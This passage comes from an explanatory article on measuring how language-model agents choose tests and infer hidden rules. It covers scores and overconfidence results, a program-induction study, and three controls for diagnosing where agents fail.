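Louapre also calculates a score without stakes, which ignores wrong guesses and treats the model as having guessed as soon as its current rule was correct. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest ordinary score, 17.0, and would have scored 20.5 without stakes. It lost the 3.5 points through wrong or late guesses.

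GPT-5.2 at high effort solved 95% of its rounds but scored only about 15. It made 0.28 wrong guesses per round, but after first stating the correct rule it waited an average of 3.5 turns before guessing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also lost more than four points compared with its score without stakes, mainly because it guessed wrongly too often. Waiting to run another test can be reasonable, however, because several other rules may still fit the cards when a model first states the correct one.

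All 12 models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. These figures may overstate the problem, because a correct guess ends the round, while a wrong rule held confidently for many turns counts as an error on each turn. Louapre did not analyse how well the models chose their cards, and no people played for comparison.

### When better questions are not enough

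*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* separates the choice of tests from the supply of hypotheses by using the same language model throughout and changing only how code selects inputs. The model proposes 64 programs that might match a hidden Python function, and the paper's method selects the input that best distinguishes them. Suppose the first example is 2 → 4 and the three equally likely candidates are x + 2, 2x and x². For an input of 1, the candidates give 3, 2 and 1, so the function's output identifies the right one. For an input of 0, x + 2 gives 2 and the other two give 0, so an output of 0 leaves two candidates. The first test provides 1.58 bits of information on average, and the second provides 0.92.

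The paper compares this method with random inputs on 1,114 functions, starting from one example. The chosen inputs gave about twice as much guaranteed information per question and reduced the number of examples needed per problem by 0.3 to 1.2. But for all six models, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy with random inputs. Returning the most probable program without asking any questions lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

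The outcomes show why choosing better inputs added so little. Depending on the model, 13% to 49% of runs ended because no proposed program fitted the known examples, 34% to 63% returned a wrong program, and 17% to 33% returned a correct one. The method stops when programs that behave alike hold more than half of the total probability. The models assigned too much probability to wrong programs, so the method often stopped before a question could rule them out. Runs that returned a program had used an average of only two or three examples out of 30 allowed. All six models were small or medium-sized and dated from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might propose the right program more often.

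### Separating the failures with controls

Three additions to an ordinary run can separate most of these failures.

1. **Log the hypothesis.** Ask the agent for its current rule on every turn and mark each rule in the same way as the final guess. The log shows whether the agent guessed too early or withheld a correct rule, and whether each test could have refuted its hypothesis. Because stating a rule may change what the agent does next, run some games without the log. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, reduced this problem by removing their questions about the rule from the agent's later context.
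2. **Replay the evidence.** Show a fresh copy of the model the tests and outcomes from the agent's game, without the agent's hypotheses, and ask for the rule. If it succeeds where the agent failed, the evidence was good enough and the agent probably clung to a wrong hypothesis or lost track of earlier results. If it also fails, give another copy evidence that the tester knows to be sufficient. Success then points to the agent's choice of tests, and failure to induction.
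3. **Supply the true rule.** Let the agent play with the rule in its prompt. Any remaining failures come from misreading the rule, planning or carrying out the actions.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) explains that replaying evidence resembles a yoked experiment in animal learning, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses the same idea to compare several ways of learning from one experimental history. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) offers a simpler variant that selects part of each experiment at random instead of letting the agent choose it.

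Results from two benchmarks suggest that newer models often have more trouble gathering evidence than using it. In AdaExploreBench, agents choose actions in settings such as finance and healthcare under a hidden rule that changes without warning. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9% on a scale where random choice scores 0. When past cases stayed visible, agents depended less on their own tests and scores rose by 9.4 points on average, although Qwen3.8-27B explored less and did worse.

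In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find which variables directly affect an outcome. It was right in 14 of 15 cases when given experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, but in nine of 15 when given the same amount of data from experiments that left the others free. With only 15 pairs, McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.06, so the difference could be chance. Across the benchmark, the researchers attribute 94.5% of agents' errors to experimental design. This percentage may understate weaknesses in inference, because they assign each error to the earliest stage that failed, and an agent that never ran the necessary experiment could not misinterpret its results.

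A larger budget is a poor substitute for these controls. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised success from 17% to 78%, but even then agents ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of games. They succeeded mostly by trying more candidates.

Combining the controls shows where an agent loses games. Suppose an agent plays 100 games, wins 40 and logs the correct rule in 45. A fresh copy of the agent finds the rule in 50 games when given the agent's evidence and in 85 when given evidence the tester chose. With the true rule in its prompt, the agent wins 90. The largest loss, 35 games (85 minus 50), comes from the agent's choice of tests. Applying its rules perfectly would alone add only about five wins, because the agent has the correct rule in 45 games.
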